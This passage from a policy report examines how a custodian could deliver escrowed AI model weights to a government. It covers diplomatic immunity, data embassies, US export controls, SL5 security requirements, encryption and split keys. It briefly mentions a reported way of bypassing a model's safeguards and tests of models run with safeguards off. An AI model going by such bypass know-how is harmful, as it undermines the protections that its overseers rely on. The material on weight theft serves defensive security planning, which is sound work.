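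Such an order might still come too late. The court issued this one 90 days after the seizure, and Australia returned the material after more than 17 months. If the material had been a drive holding model weights, open models would probably have caught up with that model by then. The quickest protection came from the court's president, who wrote to Australia the day after Timor-Leste filed its case and asked it to do nothing that would prejudice Timor-Leste's rights. Five days later the Attorney-General told ASIO to seal the material. Officials could have copied a drive many times in the three weeks between the seizure and that instruction, though Australia said that ASIO had not inspected any of the documents.

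The court could act only because both countries had already accepted its jurisdiction, which many states have not done. A beneficiary would need to check whether each country on the route has accepted it, or write a faster procedure into its own transit agreement.

### Files on a company's servers

Many governments now keep data with cloud companies, which store it on their own computers and may pass it to subcontractors. Lord Sumption's control test is not simple to apply to such data. He said that a document given to a third party with the embassy's authority loses its immunity in that form. A hostile government could argue that an embassy does this whenever it uploads a file to a company's server.

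Raab-Gray and Marelli argue against that reading. A customer who uploads a file does not mean to give up its confidentiality, and contracts with providers usually require them to keep it secret. They adopt a definition of control by the legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, under which the owner keeps control as long as it can access, change, delete or transfer the data. Control need not be exclusive, so the owner keeps it even if the provider can do some of those things too. Raab-Gray and Marelli also cite the International Court of Justice's ruling on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The court found that Iran was still violating the embassy's archives while the occupiers claimed to have its documents, so the embassy's loss of exclusive control had not ended their protection.

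The Tehran ruling is weaker support than it looks, because the embassy lost its papers by force, whereas a cloud customer hands over data voluntarily. The argument from confidentiality is stronger, because governments have long sent secret papers by post or in the care of an aircraft captain without giving up their rights, and paying a company to store a file is similar. Raab-Gray and Marelli both work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has an interest in a broad rule, but the United Nations and some states have taken similar positions.

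Even if the data keeps its protection, the owner may never learn that it needs to object. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the United States has signed agreements with Britain and Australia that let each side's authorities request data directly from the other's companies. Raab-Gray and Marelli point out that some laws of this kind allow a government to forbid the company from telling its customer. The officials making the request may also know nothing about diplomatic immunities.

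A beneficiary that had to use a company's servers could encrypt the weights first and keep the key at its embassy. The company could then hand over only an unreadable copy, and the embassy would have a better claim that its staff controlled access, as Lord Sumption's test requires. The beneficiary could also rent servers that nobody else uses. Raab-Gray and Marelli think that a section of a data centre reserved for one customer might count as that customer's premises, while space on shared servers would not. No government has clearly endorsed the idea.

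### Data embassies

Some governments have avoided these doubts by signing agreements about particular data centres. Estonia keeps many of its public records only in digital form and wanted copies that would survive an attack or an occupation. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies in a data centre there, which became known as the first data embassy. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

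A data embassy has no diplomats, so the Vienna Convention does not obviously apply to it. The Tallinn Manual experts thought that even an online "virtual embassy" is not inviolable unless its servers are in a real embassy. The protection of Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg therefore depends on what Luxembourg has promised.

The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, in force since September 2023, borrows several clauses from Estonia's. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the ICRC's part of a data centre without permission, but they may assume permission in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg must not interfere with the ICRC's data "by cyber means". If Luxembourg provides the data centre, it must protect it as well as its own. It must also exclude ICRC data from any agreement that lets foreign authorities request data for criminal investigations, which addresses the problem with laws like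 the CLOUD Act.

More recent plans would use data embassies for AI as well as storage. In February 2025, France and the United Arab Emirates said they wanted to set up "virtual data embassies" to support AI and cloud services in both countries. That April, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments that sign an agreement with the kingdom operate data centres there under their own laws. A beneficiary that lacked the hardware at home might run a large model in such a data centre.

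Such an arrangement could remove the need to ship the weights across a border. If the custodian's vault and the beneficiary's data embassy were in the same country, staff could carry the drive from one to the other under the host's protection, and only the host government would have to agree.

Other governments would owe the data embassy much less. Austria accepts that data embassies are inviolable but stresses that the agreements bind only the states that sign them. It also says that a cyber operation that destroys a government's data in a data embassy may violate the sovereignty of both the owner and the host. A thief who copied model weights, however, would not destroy them. Most of the Tallinn experts would not consider remote copying a breach of international law unless the data belonged to an embassy's archives.

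### The link to a data embassy

A data embassy protects data mainly while it is stored in the host country. Ministries at home still have to access it, and if they run a model there, every question and answer travels over a cable. Many of those questions would themselves be sensitive, for example if a defence ministry asked the model to find weaknesses in the ministry's networks.

The host state can promise to protect its own part of the link. Luxembourg's agreement with the ICRC makes data in transit inviolable and expressly forbids interception, but only in Luxembourg and on infrastructure it controls. Traffic between Luxembourg and Estonia has to cross other countries or their waters, and those countries have signed no such agreement.

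Article 40 may not fill the gap. It protects "official correspondence and other official communications in transit", which would seem to cover a ministry's messages to its own data centre. But it requires transit countries to give the same protection as the receiving state, which suggests that the drafters had embassies' messages in mind. A transit country could argue that traffic between a ministry and a server has nothing to do with a diplomatic mission. The beneficiary could strengthen its claim by sending the traffic through its real embassy in the host country, though this would be somewhat slower and less convenient. It could also ask the main transit countries to sign separate agreements not to intercept, store or block traffic to the data embassy.

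None of those promises would give the beneficiary the independence of having its own copy at home. If the two fell out, the host could cut the power or the connection without entering the data centre or reading any files. The agreement might forbid this, but the beneficiary would lose access to the model while it complained, the same risk it faced with its original supplier.

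## Moving released weights: security evidence and a worked transfer

Model weights are small enough to send over a commercial internet connection. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another name for weights), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which takes about 37 minutes to send over a steady connection of 10 gigabits per second. At two bytes each, the transfer takes about an hour and a quarter. Kimi K3 needs no custodian, because anyone can download it, but it gives a rough idea of how much data a custodian of a closed model might have to move, since the makers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts.

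The small size also helps thieves. An official who could read an unencrypted drive at one gigabyte per second could copy it in 47 minutes, which is shorter than many customs delays.

A custodian can therefore send the weights over a network or by courier. The best technical argument for using a courier comes from work on protecting stored weights.

### Why the draft SL5 standard asks for a drive

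In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of security for model weights. A site at the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI companies that want to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A custodian that kept several companies' models in one vault could expect the same kind of attacker.

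Under the draft, weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and with no direct network link to any other enclave. Users outside can send questions in and get answers out, but hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if an intruder controls all the software in the enclave. Answers are tiny compared with the weights, so a low cap lets them through while making theft very slow. The draft doesn't specify the cap, but at one megabit per second, for example, copying out 2.8 terabytes would take about 259 days.

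The same limit applies to legitimate deliveries. The custodian could install a fast link for them, but an intruder might use it too and would need only 37 minutes. The draft therefore requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against such attackers. The usual protection is an inline encryptor, a device that scrambles everything passing through a connection. For links between distant sites in the less sensitive parts of a company's network, their draft requires at least two encryptors in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They list as an open question whether even several in a row would be enough, and ask for evidence.

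The rule could be very expensive for AI companies, because it might prevent them from training one model across several distant sites. It would cost a custodian much less, since a custodian delivers a finished model once. However, the draft is only version 0.1 and is meant for companies moving weights between their own secure sites.

A custodian could respect the purpose of the rule and still use a cable for most of the journey. Its staff could encrypt the weights inside the vault, carry them out on a drive and upload them from a computer that has never been connected to the vault. An attacker on the internet would then have no route into the vault. A literal reading of the draft would not allow this, and anyone along the cable route could record the encrypted file. The risk from such a recording depends on how well the custodian protects the key.

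### Encryption, hashes and split keys

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn a file into what looks like random noise. A key is commonly 256 bits long, short enough to write on a slip of paper as 64 characters. If the custodian encrypts the weights in the vault, someone who copies the drive in transit cannot use the copy without the key.

Storing an encrypted copy to decrypt later is a smaller worry for weights than for diplomatic cables, which can embarrass a government decades afterwards. If open models catch up within months, a copy that takes ten years to decrypt has little value.

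A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file, and it can be used to detect alteration because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. With a well-designed hash function, nobody knows how to make an altered file with the same hash. The developer calculates the hash when it deposits the model, the custodian publishes it, and the beneficiary recalculates it after decrypting the file and checks that the two match. The beneficiary should not rely on a hash that arrives with the drive, because someone who replaced the file could replace the hash too.

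A matching hash proves that the beneficiary has the file the developer deposited, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. It also does not cover the drive's built-in software, which an official could alter to attack the first computer that reads the drive. The beneficiary should therefore open the drive on a disconnected computer that it can discard.

The custodian should send the key only after the encrypted file has arrived. If officials seize the drive on the way, they cannot read it, and the custodian can destroy that key and send a new copy encrypted with another. The two sides could avoid sending a secret key at all if the beneficiary created a pair of keys at home and gave the custodian the public one, which can encrypt a file but not decrypt it. However, the usual methods of creating such pairs rely on mathematical problems, and someone is more likely to solve those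 one day than to break a good ordinary cipher. A government that distrusts these methods may prefer to carry a secret key instead.

A single key is easy to lose or steal, so the custodian may want to split it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979, based on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. The custodian picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and draws the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². It then gives each of five holders one point on the curve. The points are (1, 12), (2, 21), (3, 34), (4, 51) and (5, 72).

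Any three holders can reconstruct the curve and find the key, which is the curve's value at x = 0. The first three, for example, calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, so two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

With a three-of-five split, the beneficiary can lose two shares and still open the file, while a thief has to obtain three. If five governments or organisations hold the shares, any three can release the model or block its release by refusing. A beneficiary in dispute with the developer's government would not want that government and two close allies among the five.

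Hardware modules that erase their keys if someone opens the case, which banks already use, can protect a key or a share in transit. A customs officer who drilled into such a module would learn nothing, but the beneficiary would lose the key. Rough handling by a courier might also erase it. The custodian therefore has to keep a copy until the beneficiary confirms that it has decrypted the weights.

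| Measure | Detention | Copying | Alteration | Refusal of passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | No effect | Makes a copy useless without the key | Officials can still damage the file | No effect |
| Publishing a hash | No effect | No effect | Reveals any change to the file | No effect |
| Sending the key separately | No effect on the drive | A thief has to intercept both deliveries | No effect | No effect |
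| Splitting the key three-of-five | Two shares can go missing | A thief needs three shares | A spare share can replace a damaged one | Shares can take different routes |
| Hardware that erases keys | Can turn a delay into a loss | Protects the key if officials open the module | Shows that someone has interfered | No effect |

None of these measures can free a detained drive or make a third state let one in. Only another copy, sent by a different route or by cable, deals with those risks. Encryption helps indirectly against detention because it makes extra copies safe to send.

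The protection also ends when the beneficiary decrypts the weights, because a computer normally needs the plain numbers to run the model. If the ministry's data centre has weak security, a foreign intelligence service can break in after delivery instead of intercepting the courier. Thiergart and colleagues list what a secure site needs, including shielded rooms, staff who work in pairs, and chips that run only approved code. Few ministries are likely to have all of this, so the weights may be easier to steal from the data centre than at any airport.

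### Official use and ownership

A drive of weights probably counts as an article for official use if the beneficiary's own ministries will run the model, though a hostile government could dispute it. The decryption key is much easier to justify, because governments have sent code books and cipher machines in diplomatic bags for generations, and a slip of paper with a 64-character key on it is the same kind of article. If the encrypted weights are sent by cable and only the key goes in the bag, there is little room to dispute whether the contents belong there.

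The beneficiary has to acquire the drive, the key and the right to use the weights, but not necessarily all at once. The Oschadbank seizure suggests that a ministry rather than a state company should own the drive from the moment it leaves the vault. The right to use the weights should begin at the same moment. Otherwise, while the drive was in a third state, the developer could claim that the beneficiary had no right to the copy on it.

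The key should come last. A buyer who takes ownership early normally bears the loss if goods disappear on the way, but a drive costs a few hundred dollars and the custodian can make another. The release agreement should require the custodian to replace lost drives as often as necessary.

State immunity protects property. A cable transfer involves no drive for the beneficiary to own, and the file itself is hard to treat as the beneficiary's property while it passes through another country's cables. The beneficiary would have to rely on the rules for official correspondence and on the encryption.

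### The US directive of June 2026

Export law can stop a release before the drive reaches an airport. The clearest example is the June 2026 directive that cut European agencies off from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

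The government was apparently concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, and that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

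The restrictions lasted 18 days. A government that already held its own copy could have kept running the model throughout, but one whose copy was still in a custodian's vault might have had to wait, depending on whether the restrictions applied to copies held there.

The legal form matters because the government can use it without warning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The article calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

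Mayer Brown also notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that it had previously advised companies, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

These objections would help a custodian less than they helped Anthropic's customers. The Cato Institute quotes the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and fit badly with AI systems that answer anonymous users on demand. A custodian that hands a drive to a named government is making that kind of discrete transfer. Even if a court decided that the June directive had gone too far, it could still uphold a rule on delivering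 weights.

### Weights already abroad

Weights in a vault outside the United States could still be subject to American export law. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cites the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction. A re-export sends a controlled item from one foreign country to another, while an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country.

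Either term could apply to a release. If an American developer's weights were in a vault in Switzerland, handing them to another country's embassy in Bern might be an in-country transfer, and flying them to that country's capital might be a re-export.

The United States has already written such a rule for weights. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, a regulation of January 2025 required licences to export, re-export or transfer within a country the weights of the most advanced models. It also included a "foreign direct product" rule, which the United States usually uses to control goods made abroad with American technology. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

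The government never enforced the regulation. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the listed control on weights. As of December 2026, that list therefore no longer has an entry for advanced model weights, though the June directive shows that the government can act without one.

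Morrison Foerster reports that, under the same November rule, controls on advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies cover later re-exports and changes of use, even if the holder had no part in the original sale. A custodian should expect the government to argue that its controls follow weights in the same way.

The June letter would probably not have bound a custodian directly, because it informed only Anthropic. The department could send the custodian a separate letter. American officials could not enforce it inside a vault that the host country had agreed to treat as inviolable, but they could punish American staff, suppliers and developers who helped with the release. They could also restrict the hardware. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.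 A beneficiary in one of those countries could receive the weights but have too few chips to run them.

Under a 2016 Commerce Department rule, sending unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if strong encryption protects it from sender to recipient. This exemption does not cover storage in countries such as China and Russia. But handing over the key needs the same permission as handing over the technology. If the rule covers weights, the custodian could send the beneficiary an encrypted file without a licence, and the question of whether it needed one would arise only when it released the key.

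The key is also where an export control would work best. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that controls work only at the right chokepoints. Giving a beneficiary the key has the same effect as publication, because no later order can take the weights back.

The safest time to deal with export law is before the developer deposits the model. The custodian could refuse any deposit without a licence that covers both the journey to the vault and every later release to a listed beneficiary. American regulators can normally suspend or revoke a licence, so it would be better to have a treaty in which the United States promised not to. The host country would have to make the same promise under its own export law. If the developer's government refused, it would at least reveal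 its intentions before anyone relied on the scheme.

### One transfer by four routes

No published proposal appears to compare ways of delivering weights from a custodian, so the comparison below is inferred from the treaties, the incidents and ordinary security practice.

Suppose a custodian holds a closed model about the size of Kimi K3. The developer has stopped serving the beneficiary, and the custodian has agreed to release the weights. The beneficiary has an embassy in the host country. There is no direct flight, so a courier must change planes in a third state with close ties to the developer's government. All three countries have joined the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations. The host and the beneficiary have also joined the custodian's own convention, but the third state has not.

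The beneficiary could use an open model instead, but would lose some capability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July on 41 recent flaws in a web browser component. The most serious result possible was for a model to run its own code on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did it on about 20 of the flaws. That is a large difference for a government that wants to find such flaws in its own systems before attackers do.

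**The beneficiary's own bag.** The ambassador signs for the encrypted drive at the vault, and the embassy seals it in a diplomatic bag and gives it to a courier. The third state may not open or detain the bag in transit, even though it never joined the custodian's convention. It could still refuse the courier a visa, and an airline could refuse to carry an unscreened bag. If officials secretly opened the bag, they could not read the drive, because the key is not in the bag. The journey takes a day or two if nobody interferes.

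**The custodian's bag.** The custodian's staff carry the drive to the beneficiary's capital and hand it over there. The advantage is that they can inspect the data centre first. But the third state has no obligation to the custodian, so its customs officers may lawfully treat the sealed box as ordinary luggage and open it. The custodian could negotiate a transit agreement, which might take years, or charter a direct flight. This route works well only if every country where the aircraft lands has accepted the custodian's convention.

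A ministry can send the drive as ordinary state cargo by hiring a freight company. State immunity may block a creditor's court order, but it might not stop a customs officer from demanding a licence. Singapore and Oschadbank each waited about two months to get their property back. This method makes sense for heavy servers but not for a single drive. The beneficiary should ship the servers empty and load the weights after they arrive.

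**Encrypted data by cable, with only the key carried.** The custodian uploads the encrypted file, which the beneficiary receives within the hour. The third state may record the file. It may also block the connection, but the beneficiary can then download the file again through another country. An embassy courier then carries the key in a diplomatic bag. The weakness is that anyone who recorded the file needs only the key, whereas a thief would need both the drive and the key if the data were carried on a drive, so the custodian should split the key.

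| Route | Legal protection in the third state | What could still go wrong | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary's diplomatic bag | Article 40 forbids opening or detention in transit | Refused entry, a missed flight, secret opening | A drive, if the cable is slow or the custodian forbids it |
| Custodian's bag | None without a separate agreement | Lawful inspection or seizure | Direct flights between members |
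| Ordinary state cargo | State immunity, which may not bind customs officers | Licensing disputes and long detention | Heavy hardware with no weights on it |
| Encrypted data, key carried | Strong for the key in its bag; doubtful for the file | Recording of the file, then theft of the key | Most transfers |

The custodian could also send the data before any dispute arises, giving each possible beneficiary an encrypted copy soon after the developer deposits the model. Most of the delivery would then take place while relations were good, and a release would only require delivering the 64-character key. However, the developer might object to having encrypted copies in many capitals, and the custodian would have to send new copies for each new model.

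A transfer on this plan could go as follows:

1. The beneficiary downloads the encrypted file, calculates its hash and confirms that it matches the custodian's.
2. The custodian's inspectors visit the data centre where the model will run.
3. When the developer cuts off service, the custodian checks that the release conditions hold and splits the key into five shares.
4. The embassy sends one share home in a coded message. Two couriers each carry another, in a sealed envelope inside a diplomatic bag, and only one of them passes through the third state. The custodian keeps the last two in reserve.
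5. The beneficiary combines three shares on a disconnected computer, decrypts the weights and compares them with the hash that the developer calculated at deposit.

If the third state turns one courier back, the custodian hands over a reserve share and the embassy sends it another way. The envelopes stay sealed so that nobody at the embassy sees three shares. The embassy could save time by sending all three shares in coded messages, but then the model would be only as safe as the embassy's cipher system, and many of Crypto AG's customers unknowingly relied on rigged cipher machines for decades.

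The plan fails if the beneficiary has no reliable connection or if the custodian strictly follows the SL5 draft. In either case, the encrypted drive should go in the beneficiary's own bag, preferably with a duplicate sent by another route. The key should still follow separately. A beneficiary with a data embassy in the host country can avoid the third state.

### Escrow, licences and locks

Published proposals contain parts of such a scheme but have other aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a hypothetical arrangement in which the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it used powerful AI against its rivals. The paper identifies three problems. The depositor could steal the assets back. If the assets are due back on a fixed date, the depositor can wait until they are returned and then attack. A deposit large enough to deter an attack may also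 be politically impossible.

Its most developed answer is to keep many AI chips in another country and let the United States use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

Weights would make a poor deposit of this kind, because the depositor keeps the original and loses only its exclusive use. For the same reason, theft from the vault is less of a problem, at least if the thief is the depositor. A government that wanted to prevent a release would have to destroy every copy, not just take one. Destroying all the keys would make encrypted copies in the beneficiaries' capitals useless, so the custodian should keep the key shares in several countries.

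*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is closer to a release scheme. It proposes an international agency that would promote access to AI and the sharing of its benefits, and would monitor whether countries followed the agency's safety and security rules. A custodian could likewise tie access to compliance by giving the key only to a government whose data centre had passed inspection.

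The hard part is choosing the standard. According to the same paper, written in September 2024, no AI company had yet reached even Security Level 3, and the SL5 draft is meant to make Level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. If a custodian insisted on Level 5 today, it would probably never release anything, but accepting a weak site might let every capable intelligence service steal the model. It would make sense to set a stricter standard for a model that could do more damage, and to lower it as open models caught up.

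Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI companies negotiate guarantees of access, alongside other measures such as using open models and running models on their own hardware. A right to obtain weights from a custodian would be a strong guarantee, but suppliers may refuse to grant a right they cannot withdraw.

A locked model might persuade them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists model locking and offline licensing among the hardware controls that could enforce a pause in AI development. Broadly, a lock would let a model run only on approved chips, and an offline licence would let a chip work only until the licence expired. Locking released weights would make them useless on a thief's own computers if they were stolen from the beneficiary's data centre.

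Control of the lock would also matter. If the beneficiary needed a new licence from the developer every month, the developer's government could switch the model off, which is the danger the beneficiary was trying to escape. The custodian could issue the licences instead, though member governments might put pressure on it. Locking the model permanently to particular chips would avoid renewals, but the beneficiary would then need the custodian's help whenever those chips wore out.

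The hardware to protect delivered weights is not ready either. It would have to withstand a government that owned the building and could take the chips apart. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of current commercial chips do not claim they resist physical attack, and that security features take years to develop. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research which work on AI security was most important. Hardware that protects weights while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Both were listed as still needing to be built. For now, a custodian that worries about theft after delivery can do little more than inspect the site first and keep the key until it is satisfied.
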